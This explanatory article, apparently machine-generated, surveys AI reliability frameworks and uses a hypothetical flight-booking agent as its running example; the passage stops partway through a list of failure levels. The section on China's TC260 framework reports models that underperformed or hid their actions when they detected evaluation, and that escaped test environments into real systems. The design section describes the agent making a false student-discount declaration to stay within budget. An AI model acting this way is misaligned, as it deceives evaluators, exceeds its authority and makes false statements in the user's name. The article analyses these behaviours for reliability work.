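# Reliability Frameworks Across the AI Lifecycle and Trust in Deployed Agents

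## What reliability, trustworthiness and trust mean for AI systems

A reliability framework for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of rules or recommendations for the organisations that build and run AI systems. It covers what they should do at each stage of a system's life, from design to retirement, so that other people can depend on the system. Standards bodies, regulators and engineers have written such frameworks, some voluntary and some legally binding. Most of their vocabulary is older than modern AI, and it includes exact definitions of words that people use interchangeably in conversation, such as "reliable", "accurate", "safe" and "trustworthy".

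An invented example helps distinguish reliability, trustworthiness and trust. A travel company offers its customers an AI agent, which is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as browsers, databases or payment services. A customer types that she must be in London by noon on Tuesday and can spend $600. The agent searches for flights, picks one, fills in her passport details, pays with her stored card and sends her a confirmation. It makes 10,000 such bookings a month with customers' money. The company would like to call the agent reliable, which raises the question of what that claim would commit the company to.

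### Reliability and the words around it

The usual definition of reliability is the ability of an item to perform as required, without failure, for a stated period under stated conditions. It comes from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness published in 2022. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted this wording in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which it is now revising. In the framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, NIST adds that the period can be the whole lifetime of the system.

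The period matters more than it may seem to. Reliability engineers write R(t) for the probability that a system runs until time t without failing, and for a booking agent it is natural to count bookings instead of hours. If each booking fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n bookings in a row without a failure is

R(n) = (1 − p)^n.

If an agent gets one booking in a thousand wrong, a customer who books four trips a year has a 99.6% chance of a year without a failure. The company, which handles 10,000 bookings a month, should expect about ten failures a month, and its chance of a month without any is roughly 1 in 22,000. The company therefore cannot honestly promise a month without failures, only a failure rate.

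Accuracy is a narrower idea: how close results come to the true values, or to values that people accept as true. An accuracy figure belongs to a set of results, usually a test set, and has no clock in it. Imagine ten wrong bookings scattered over the month, and then imagine the same ten within one hour, after an airline has changed the way its website displays dates. Accuracy for the month is 99.9% in both cases. But the agent makes about fourteen bookings in an average hour, so in the second case most of the people who used it in that hour got a wrong ticket. (The formula above no longer applies there either, since the failures share a cause.)

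Now suppose that the agent books the wrong airport every time. When a city has several airports, it always picks the one with the cheapest fares, which is ninety minutes out of town. In psychological testing, where reliability means repeatability, people would call this consistent behaviour "reliable but not valid". Under the ISO definition, a reliable system has to perform *as required*, so the agent's reliability depends on how the requirement was written. If the requirement was "the airport the customer needs", the agent fails at each of these bookings and is unreliable. If it was "the cheapest flight to the named city", the agent meets it without failure, and the mistake is in the requirement. Validation should catch such a mistake. NIST, quoting the quality standard ISO 9000, describes validation as confirmation, from objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific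 intended use. Validity therefore depends on the intended use, and the same agent might suit backpackers well.

A robust system maintains its performance when inputs, tools or surroundings vary. An agent that books a ticket correctly when every web page loads on time, but buys it twice when the payment page stalls, is not robust. It can still be reliable in the strict sense if the company's claim covers only days when the payment page works, though such a narrow claim would be inadequate for customers. NIST defines robustness more broadly than most engineers would, including uses that nobody anticipated, and asks that a system in an unexpected setting at least keep potential harm to people low.

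Finally, a system can be safe without being reliable, and the reverse is also possible. ISO/IEC TS 5723 defines a safe system as one that, under defined conditions, does not put life, health, property or the environment at risk. An agent that hands every booking request back to the customer puts no money at risk, but it is unreliable because it never books a trip. Another agent could fail only once in 10,000 bookings, an excellent record by number of failures, and still be unsafe because that one failure empties the customer's account.

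### The three parts of a reliability claim

In each of these cases, the verdict depended on a detail that the word "reliable" leaves out. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) set the rule that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. They object to quoting average scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as if these showed reliability. An average score measures what a system is capable of, but not the probability that it will work repeatedly in use without unacceptable side effects.

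The definition of failure has to cover more than wrong results. Pan and colleagues include unacceptable ways of reaching a result, such as unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools. The booking agent may buy the right ticket and still fail because it sent the customer's passport number to a site that didn't need it. Giving inaccurate information can also be a failure, even if the system takes no other action. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that they cite, an airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. An airline that counted only crashes and outages as failures would have missed this one.

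Pan and colleagues make two debatable choices in defining failure. First, they count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete and stops or asks a human. That seems right for a single doubtful booking, but an agent that asks about everything could score very well, so the definition of failure also needs a limit on needless questions. Second, they count a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure. If the agent guesses a customer's travel date correctly, that customer has no complaint, but it may guess wrong for the next one. This rule is hard to apply because, as Pan and colleagues concede, a fluent written chain of reasoning can be made up after the fact, so a clean-looking trace is weak evidence that the reasoning was valid.

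The operating envelope is the range of users, tasks, tools and conditions that the claim covers. Pan and colleagues want it to include expected changes in conditions over time, as well as hostile conditions, such as a web page with hidden instructions for the agent. A narrow envelope makes a claim easier to support but less useful. If the company tested the agent only on return flights within Europe, its claim does not cover a four-leg trip through countries that require transit visas, even if customers assume it does.

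Evidence comes from test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) before release, and from monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. Pan and colleagues argue that this evidence holds only while conditions stay materially the same. When the model, a prompt, a tool or a workflow changes, the old results may no longer describe the deployed system, and the affected parts need retesting.

With all three parts, the travel company's claim would be much longer than "our agent is reliable", but a customer, an auditor or a court could check it. The company might state that, for customers who write in English and want economy flights on the listed airlines, the agent buys a wrong, duplicate or unauthorised ticket at most a stated number of times per 10,000 bookings, according to tests of this version and the booking records since its release.

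### What changes when the system is an agent

Much of this thinking comes from industries where failures can kill people. Aviation engineers count failures per flight hour and report incidents so that a fault found in one aircraft leads to repairs across the fleet. Nuclear engineers use fault trees, diagrams that trace how several minor faults could combine into a major accident. Pan and colleagues think the general methods of reliability engineering also apply to AI. Engineers can still list in advance how each part may fail (failure mode and effects analysis), stress a system to expose rare failures sooner, and log each failure with its repair.

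They also carry over exposure, the amount of use over which failures are counted. Pan and colleagues studied records of self-driving cars that four companies tested on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The records contain 479 disengagements, occasions on which a car left autonomous mode. Ranking the companies by disengagements per mile gives a different order than ranking them by raw counts. Failures also came in clusters at two of the companies. Monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent failures would produce at Waymo and about three times at Pony AI, while the variance at Cruise and Zoox was close to what independence predicts. Anyone who applied the simple formula for R(n) to Waymo's or Pony AI's fleet would have been too confident in the result. For an agent, exposure could be measured in task-hours or tool calls instead of miles.

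These methods are easy to apply to a fixed program, such as an old-fashioned fare calculator, which returns the same fare for the same input and data until a programmer edits it. An agent built on a language model is different, first because it is more variable. The model generates text partly by chance, so two customers with identical requests may get different flights, and one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

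The parts also keep changing. Airlines redesign their websites, developers replace their models with new versions, and an agent that stores memories of earlier tasks changes its own later behaviour. In an example from Pan and colleagues, an AI maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Each part, taken alone, appears to have worked. In such cases, the whole system of model, documents, tools and people has to be reliable, so a score for the model alone is limited evidence of reliability.

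The booking agent also acts on its output. If a fare calculator shows a wrong price, a person may notice before paying, but a booking agent that makes the same mistake will already have paid. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, states in a 2026 framework for its examiners that a simple rule-based agent allowed to start transactions could pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. By that reasoning, the booking agent deserves more caution than a much more sophisticated system that only suggests itineraries.

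The OCC writes "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of AI because President Trump's Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use that name in their non-statutory documents. The order changes the name but not the legal scope of the technology, according to Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). In the industry, "superintelligence" usually means a system that exceeds human ability, but the federal term does not. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both SI and AI on agency websites.

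### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Trustworthiness is the set of properties, of a system and of the people who operate it, that would justify depending on the system. Reliability is one of them. NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST places "valid and reliable" underneath the rest as a necessary condition, but it is not sufficient. A booking agent that never buys a wrong ticket may still leak passport numbers or quote higher fares to some groups of customers than to others. NIST also calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics" and warns that the characteristics trade off against each other.

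Trust, by contrast, is a property of the person who depends on the system. Many researchers start from a definition in a management paper, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that this party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. The customer who hands over her card number and goes to bed fits this definition. The paper also distinguishes trust from predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment and so won't risk bringing any.

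Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three perceived qualities in the other party. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so someone may deserve trust with numerical work but not with clients. Integrity means holding to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Benevolence means wanting to do that person good, apart from any profit motive. Each quality can vary by degrees and independently of the others, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust.

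They devised the scheme for people who deal with other people. Ability applies easily enough to software, but it is far from clear that a booking agent can have benevolence. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated machines, replaces the three qualities with performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The customer should look hardest at purpose. Suppose that the agent always prefers the airline that pays the travel company the highest commission. It is competent and, after a few trips, even predictable, but it serves the travel company's interests rather than the customer's. The travel company is a business and cannot offer benevolence free of any profit motive, so in practice the customer needs to know who pays whom when the agent chooses a flight.

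Reliance is what people do with the agent's output, whether they accept it, check it or override it. Lee and See strictly separate reliance from trust because other factors also affect it. An employee may distrust the agent but use it because her employer allows no other way to book. Someone who trusts it completely may still book by hand because setting up an account takes longer than buying one ticket. High usage is therefore not proof that people trust the agent or that it is trustworthy.

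People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and what the automation can actually do. Overtrust leads to misuse, and they give two examples. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. An Airbus A320 crashed after its pilots relied on the autopilot and failed to take over. Distrust leads to disuse, as in the paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. A customer overtrusts the booking agent if she doesn't read her confirmation until she is at the airport, and distrusts it if she repeats every fare search by hand, so that the agent saves her no work.

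According to Lee and See, trust should be specific as well as a good match overall. It should differ between functions and change with circumstances. The customer would do well to trust the agent with a simple return flight, but to check its work carefully on a trip with visa rules and on everything in the week after a major update. These distinctions describe the operating envelope from the customer's side, and she can hardly follow it if nobody has told her where it ends.

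At these failure rates, she is unlikely to learn from experience how reliable the agent is. With four bookings a year, she has a 99.6% chance of a trouble-free year if the agent fails once in a thousand bookings, and a 96% chance if it fails once in a hundred. In most years she would see no difference between the two, although one fails ten times as often. She has to base her trust on something else. Lee and See mention reputation and gossip as sources, and they repeat an observation from organisational research that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Reliability frameworks could give people a similar basis for trusting AI agents, if the evidence behind the frameworks is good.

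### Stages and roles

Several parties have to produce that evidence, and none of them sees the whole system. The developer builds a model or system, and the deployer puts it into service for users. In the example, an AI company developed the language model. The travel company deployed it, connecting it to airline websites and payment services, writing its instructions and setting its spending limits. The customer is the user. One firm can fill two of these roles, as when an AI company sells its own booking agent. NIST observes that a system's developer and deployer may see its trustworthiness differently, and says that all parties share responsibility for deciding whether AI is a suitable tool for the purpose.

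Reliability work follows the lifecycle of the system: planning and design, development, testing, deployment, use and retirement. Planning establishes what will count as a failure and sets the operating envelope, and testing supplies the first evidence of reliability. At deployment, a travel company that uses a booking agent, for example, has to decide whether that evidence covers its own customers and airlines, which the model's developer may know nothing about. During use, real bookings test whether the agent is reliable. Retirement also needs care, because an agent that the company switches off may leave behind stored card numbers and unfinished reservations.

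In practice, the stages don't always follow this order. When the developer releases a new version of the model, on a date it chooses, the travel company is back at the testing stage while its customers go on booking.

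## How the main frameworks assign reliability work to each lifecycle stage

Four sets of rules and recommendations cover who does reliability work at each stage of an AI system's lifecycle: NIST's framework in the United States, a group of international standards, the European Union's AI Act, and a framework from a Chinese standards committee. This work includes retesting the booking agent after a model update and deciding whether the results are good enough for it to keep selling tickets. The four largely agree on what an organisation should do at each stage, but differ on who has to do it and whether it is legally required. They contain hardly any figures for how often a system may fail.

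### NIST's four functions

NIST published version 1.0 of its framework in January 2023 for organisations of any size in any sector. It sorts the work into four functions. Govern covers the organisation, including its policies, training and lines of responsibility. Map establishes what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. Measure produces the evidence for decisions made under Manage, such as whether to release the system or switch it off. Govern applies throughout the other three, and NIST expects most organisations to go on to Map and then to Measure or Manage. Organisations may choose which parts to apply, so a company that "uses the NIST framework" may have done nearly all of it or very little.

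The functions divide into 72 subcategories, each of which briefly describes a finished piece of work. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, has a plain-text copy of the *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* that makes it easy to follow reliability through the subcategories.

At the design stage, the organisation documents the system's purpose, expected users and settings (Map 1.1), its scope (Map 3.3) and the limits of its knowledge (Map 2.2). Together these come close to an operating envelope. The organisation also documents the financial and other harm that errors would cause (Map 3.2) and how much risk it will tolerate (Map 1.5). The travel company would record that a wrong ticket can make someone miss a job interview as well as lose the fare, and how many wrong tickets a month it will accept. It should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. Under Manage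 2.1, the organisation considers alternatives that do not use AI, and an ordinary search form might serve some of the travel company's customers well enough.

Measure 2.5 deals with reliability most directly. The organisation demonstrates that the system it is about to deploy is valid and reliable, and documents how far the results extend beyond the conditions of development. Under Measure 2.3, it should do this in conditions similar to deployment, which for the booking agent means live airline websites or good copies of them, including slow payment pages. Under Measure 2.6, the remaining risk must stay within the organisation's tolerance, and the system must be able to fail safely, particularly outside its knowledge limits. For example, an agent that meets an unfamiliar visa rule should stop before it pays. Under Measure 1.1, the organisation records any risks that it cannot measure or chooses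 not to.

At release, the organisation decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to deploy it (Manage 1.1), and documents the remaining risks to companies that buy it and to end users (Manage 1.4). During use, the organisation monitors the system, including any pre-trained model inside it (Manage 3.2), and makes specific people responsible for overriding or deactivating the system when it doesn't work as intended (Manage 2.4). Govern 1.7 covers retiring the system safely.

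As best practice, NIST also recommends separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it. An appendix adds that, ideally, the people who verify and validate should also be separate from those who run the tests and evaluations. NIST says independent review reduces internal bias and conflicts of interest. For instance, the engineer who wrote the payment step knows which cases it handles and may well focus on those when testing. But the matching subcategory, Measure 1.3, is weaker. It calls for internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or" independent assessors, so colleagues from another team are enough. They may understand the agent better than an outsider would, but they have the same employer as the builders and probably the same launch deadline.

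The framework is weakest when one company develops a system and another deploys it. NIST acknowledges that the developer may measure risk differently from the deployer, may not disclose its metrics, and often does not know how others will use its system. The AI company in the example might report excellent scores on general web tasks, none of which involved a passport form followed by two payment pages. Because the framework is voluntary, the travel company can ask for more relevant evidence but cannot use the framework to demand it, and must rely on its contract or run the tests itself.

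Version 1.0 will soon be out of date. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of its successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The title uses the new federal name for AI, and the diagram in the announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Until NIST finalizes the draft, the finished framework is version 1.0 and its July 2024 companion profile on generative AI. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a reference page for software architects, lists the profile as a supplement to the framework.

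### The ISO/IEC standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish standards that companies anywhere can adopt. Three of these standards, all published in 2023, address most of the topics in NIST's framework.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation controls its work with AI. The organisation determines its own role (for example, whether it produces, provides or uses AI systems), assesses the risks and the effects on people, audits itself, and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists controls, several of which follow the lifecycle: specify requirements, document the design, verify and validate, plan the deployment, monitor operation and keep event logs. The organisation must explain in writing which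 controls it has adopted or left out. Under another group of controls, the organisation allocates responsibilities among itself, its suppliers and its customers. These might be the most useful part of the standard for the travel company, which would have to discuss with the AI company who retests the agent after an update.

An outside body can certify that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers only the management system. Suppose the travel company has decided to tolerate one wrong ticket in a hundred, has written this down, and reviews the figure every quarter. An auditor could find its procedures in order while 100 customers a month receive the wrong ticket.

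ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk and contains no requirements for certification. It applies ISO 31000, a general risk management standard for any kind of organisation, to AI and relates the steps of risk management to the stages of an AI system's lifecycle. As in ISO 31000, the organisation sets its own risk criteria, meaning the amount and type of risk it will or will not take.

ISO/IEC 5338 is the framework closest to an engineer's daily work. It describes lifecycle processes and builds on older standards for systems engineering (ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288) and software (ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207). Many of its processes, such as defining requirements and managing changes, apply to any software. Others, such as data engineering and continuous validation, are specific to AI. In continuous validation, a team keeps checking that a model in use still performs acceptably as the data it receives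 change, which is less necessary for a fixed program such as the fare calculator.

These standards and NIST's framework overlap so much that, as arc42 notes, there are documents called "crosswalks" that map the parts of the NIST framework to ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. A company can use them to avoid writing the same risk assessment three times. But crosswalks only match topics, so work that satisfies a voluntary recommendation may not satisfy a regulator.

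### The EU AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding law. It covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there, wherever the provider is established (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For example, it covers a Chicago travel company that offers its agent to customers in Lyon.

The Act divides most duties between "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops an AI system or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The travel company assembled the agent and offers it under its own brand, so it is both the agent's provider and its deployer. The AI company is the model's provider and has a separate set of duties.

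Most of the reliability duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and operating critical infrastructure. AI can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or lift, or a safety component of one.

For these systems, Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues through the whole lifecycle. The provider identifies foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduces them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before release, it must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The Act leaves the choice of threshold to the provider.

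According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. It must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, especially those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. The article mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Systems that keep learning after release need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the inputs for later decisions. In the instructions for use, the provider must also declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

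This declaration is the closest any of the four frameworks comes to requiring a reliability figure, but it only has to cover accuracy. A provider could declare 99.9% accuracy without disclosing how the system performs when a connected service slows down, or that most of its failures occurred within an hour of each other.

Deployers have lighter duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to competent people, ensure the input data they control are relevant to the system's purpose, and monitor the system in use. Public authorities, and companies that use high-risk systems to evaluate creditworthiness or set insurance prices, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using the system, according to a scholarly note on the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*.

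None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI under the Annex I product laws. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were both late, and that complying without them would cost companies much more.

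Systems already on the market get a further concession. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can go on selling the same type and model without extra obligations until it significantly changes the design. What counts as a significant change is reasonably clear for a lift controller. But when an agent's underlying model changes several times a year, lawyers will have to argue about which replacements are significant, and a company might delay adopting a safer model to keep its exemption.

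The booking agent, by contrast, is probably not high-risk. Annex III does not list travel booking, and the agent is not a component of a regulated product. The 2026 amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, and one of its recitals (explanatory passages at the start of a law) says that systems meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience do not perform a safety function. Articles 9, 15 and 26 will therefore not apply to the agent, even after 2027. If it sent every customer to the wrong airport, it would not infringe Article 15, though the company would still be liable to them under contract and consumer law. This would change in part if the company offered payment in instalments and used AI to check customers' creditworthiness, since credit scoring is an Annex III use.

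Two lighter duties do apply to the agent. The provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The July amendment did not postpone that rule, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The company must also take measures to support "AI literacy" among the staff who work with the agent. The European Union has loosened the wording of this duty. The old text required companies to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but they now need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Better-informed staff may catch more of the agent's mistakes, but neither duty limits the number of mistakes the agent makes.

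### China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has issued a new version of its framework every year since 2024. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) appeared in September, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The framework is not binding, and according to its preface, it aims to build consensus on good practice. Chinese companies must also follow separate, binding rules, for example on generative AI services.

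Chapter 5 of TC260's framework gives guidance for four stages: researching and developing models and algorithms, building and deploying applications, operating and managing them, and accessing and using them. These stages correspond fairly well to the parties whose responsibilities TC260's principles distinguish, which are model developers, service providers and users. The principles also call for governance that covers the whole process.

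The part on access and use has no real equivalent in the other frameworks. NIST counts end users among the people organisations should consult and inform, and the EU Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Guidance makes sense for a customer who lets an agent spend her money, because she makes decisions that affect the result, such as which card to connect and whether to read the confirmation. But it would be a poor substitute for duties on the company, because she cannot inspect or repair the agent.

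Agents have an annex to themselves, the "Agentic AI risk management framework", which is longer than the annexes on risk grading and on principles for trustworthy AI put together. The main text sorts the risks of agents into four groups, which follow the parts of an agent:

- Identity and permissions: someone steals or imitates the agent's credentials, or the agent has wider powers than its task requires. The booking agent might be able to charge any stored card when it needs only one.
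- Reasoning and planning: the agent misunderstands what the user wants, strays from a sensible path, or comes under the control of an attacker who replaces its goal.
- Calls to tools: a plug-in or outside service is malicious or overloaded, or returns contaminated data, such as a fare page with false prices.
- Memory: the agent keeps information that it should have deleted, remembers it wrongly, or loses it to a thief. An expired passport number could spoil every later booking.

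A test team can start with a list like this and use each group to choose faults to introduce on purpose. NIST's version 1.0, which predates the widespread use of such agents, has no comparable list.

TC260 also acknowledges that models decide on a statistical basis and cannot be absolutely reliable. In a box on unexpected behaviour, it cites industry reports that some models, when they detected that they were being evaluated, strategically lowered their performance or concealed their actions to get a more favourable result. Others reportedly broke out of their test environments and into real external systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations. This is a problem for all four frameworks because each relies on tests before release to show how a system will behave afterwards.

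### The frameworks side by side

The table sets out the main tasks. "Provider" has the EU meaning, so in the example it includes the travel company.

| Framework | Stage | Task | Responsible party | Legal force | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Design | Document purpose, scope, cost of errors and risk tolerance | Design team; executives take responsibility for risk decisions | Voluntary | None; the organisation sets its tolerance |
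| | Testing | Demonstrate validity and reliability in conditions similar to deployment | Ideally people who did not build the system | Voluntary | None |
| | Deployment and use | Decide on release, document remaining risks, monitor, deactivate if necessary | Deployer and operators | Voluntary | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | All stages | Run a management system with controls for each stage | The organisation that adopts it | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires it | None |
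| ISO/IEC 23894 | All stages | Identify, assess and treat risks | The organisation that adopts it | Voluntary guidance | None; the organisation sets its risk criteria |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | All stages | Follow defined engineering processes, including continuous validation | The organisation that carries out each process | Voluntary | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Design and testing | Manage risks, test against thresholds, declare accuracy | Provider | Binding from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | None in the Act; the provider must set its own |
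| | Use | Follow instructions, oversee and monitor | Deployer | Binding from the same dates | None |
| EU AI Act, systems that deal with people | Deployment | Make clear that the system is AI | Provider | Binding now | Not applicable |
| TC260 Framework 3.0 | Development | Follow safety guidance for models and algorithms | Model developer | Guidance | None in its principles |
| | Deployment and operation | Follow safety guidance for applications | Service provider | Guidance | None in its principles |
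| | Use | Follow guidance on access and use | User | Guidance | None in its principles |

### Why the frameworks leave the failure rate open

The travel company could carry out every task in the table and still not know whether ten wrong tickets a month is acceptable. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of NIST's framework, explains that the framework deliberately does not prescribe risk tolerance because the acceptable level depends heavily on the context and use, and is likely to change over time. Organisations should follow their sector's rules if it has them, and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance themselves.

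A single reliability figure for all AI systems would make no sense, because the acceptable error rate depends on the use. One error in a thousand is excellent for film recommendations but dangerously high for drug doses. Severity also varies within a sector. In travel, for example, booking the wrong country is a much worse error than booking the wrong seat. A general framework cannot account for such differences, but a regulator that knows the sector can add detail. The OCC has done so for banks with a framework for examiners that covers payments, testing, outside vendors and independent challenge, and includes illustrative risk tiers.

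A threshold also needs a trustworthy measurement, and NIST concedes that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk across different uses. It warns that people can oversimplify metrics or game them. If a law required 99.9% success but let companies choose the test, a company could reach that figure by testing its travel-booking agent on easy trips. Comparing the agent with human travel agents is also difficult, because humans make different mistakes and few companies have counted them. NIST argues that trying to eliminate risk can be counterproductive, since it diverts money and attention from the failures that matter most.

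NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives", but the company that sets the tolerance for a booking agent does not bear most of the risk. Suppose the company's terms limit its liability to a $20 booking fee, a court would uphold those terms, and a wrong $600 ticket is worthless to the customer. If the agent gets 1% of 10,000 monthly bookings wrong, customers lose $60,000 and the company pays $2,000. The company may consider that error rate reasonable. NIST recommends consulting the people a system affects, but it acknowledges that its framework will not by itself create the right incentives.

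Compliance is also hard to interpret when companies choose their own risk tolerances. One travel company might accept one wrong ticket in 10,000 and a competitor one in 100. Both can truthfully report that their remaining risk is within tolerance, although the second company's customers could get wrong tickets a hundred times as often.

In Europe, the argument is about what "appropriate" means in Article 15 of the EU AI Act. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, says the Act does not clearly define the article's key terms. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates points that an assessor can simply tick off from those that need judgement in context, and it places the suitability of accuracy thresholds in the second group. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity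 in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the robustness provisions, to which earlier research had paid little attention. Courts can apply a vague word such as "reasonable" because they have a long line of earlier cases to guide them, but Article 15 has no such cases.

The Act leaves the detail to others. Under Article 15, the Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and a company that follows the EU's harmonised standards (technical standards written to support a law) is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. These standards could contain test methods, and perhaps figures for particular uses. But they are late, which helped to delay the high-risk rules and means that nobody can yet look up what "appropriate" means for a given system.

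When NIST asked for views on the security of AI agents, a filing from Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, according to the summary in the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). A booking agent is not critical infrastructure, but if the same range applied to it, the company should expect ten failures a month at 99.9% and one every ten months at 99.999%. At the higher level, it would have about a 90% chance of getting through any given month without a failure, if failures are independent. This hundredfold difference tends to support NIST's view that the right level depends on the use.

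The figures above are percentages of bookings. If 99.9% instead refers to time in service, as in many contracts for computing services, it allows about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month and places no limit on wrong tickets. A common threshold would first require agreement on what to count. Industry seems to see the gap too. The Technology Policy Institute reports that Google called for benchmarks specific to agents in its filing, and that Anthropic and Microsoft both consider existing federal definitions of an incident unsuited to cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

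The arguments for flexibility are much stronger against one fixed number for every company than against a duty to choose a number in advance, define what counts as a failure, and publish both with the test results. Under such a duty, a company could still decide what suits its product, and customers could see what it had decided. The EU Act imposes part of this duty for high-risk systems, requiring companies to set thresholds before testing and declare the systems' accuracy. None of the four frameworks legally obliges a company to publish a failure rate for an ordinary booking agent.

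## Setting a reliability requirement at the design stage

The general frameworks leave the tolerable failure rate to each company, so the travel company has to set its own. It should do this before its engineers build the agent, because a company that has already seen the test results will be tempted to pick a threshold that the agent passes. To make the requirement testable, the company lists what the agent may do, defines failure for each action, ranks the failures by severity, states the range of conditions the agent is designed for, and decides how often each kind of failure may occur.

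### Actions and their failures

The booking agent searches fares, reads the customer's profile, fills in passenger details, pays, sends a confirmation and stores notes for next time. The company also has to write down what the agent may not do. Pan and colleagues suggest a standard operating procedure like one for a human operator, with permitted tools and targets, prohibited actions, compulsory checks, conditions for stopping, and actions that need a person's confirmation. They would specify the agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but give the agent no more authority than an untrusted software account.

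An action can fail by producing the wrong result, which is fairly easy to define. A payment fails if the agent pays twice, pays the wrong amount, or buys a ticket the customer did not ask for. An action can also produce the right result by forbidden means. Suppose the only flight that reaches London by noon costs $640, and the customer's limit is $600. The agent ticks the box for a student discount, although she is not a student, and pays $590. The flight, date and price all match her request, so a test that checks only the confirmation would record a success. But the agent has made a false declaration in her name, and the airline may refuse to let her board. The requirement should therefore state that the agent may declare only what her profile supports, and that a breach counts as a failure even if she travels without trouble.

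The company also needs rules for counting. If one faulty date format spoils 200 bookings, that can be counted as one fault to repair or as 200 wrong tickets. Both counts are useful, but a limit meant to protect customers has to count wrong tickets. The denominator also matters, because an agent that hands difficult requests back to the customer completes fewer bookings, and probably easier ones. The company could measure wrong tickets per completed booking and, separately, limit needless handbacks to perhaps one in twenty requests.

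### Four levels of failure

A list that people draw up from memory tends to contain the failures they have already seen. Pan and colleagues offer a more systematic way to search for the others, by sorting failures into four levels:

1. **Component.** A model, data source or outside service fails in the ordinary technical sense. For example, the model misreads "03/04" as 3 April instead of 4 March.
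2. **Operational loop.** The agent works in a cycle of observing, planning and acting, and something goes wrong in the cycle even though each output looks plausible. It may choose the wrong tool, rely on an old note, skip a check or retry without limit.
3. **Agent conduct.** The agent does something outside its authority, or breaks a rule on honesty, privacy, safety or human oversight. The false student discount belongs here.
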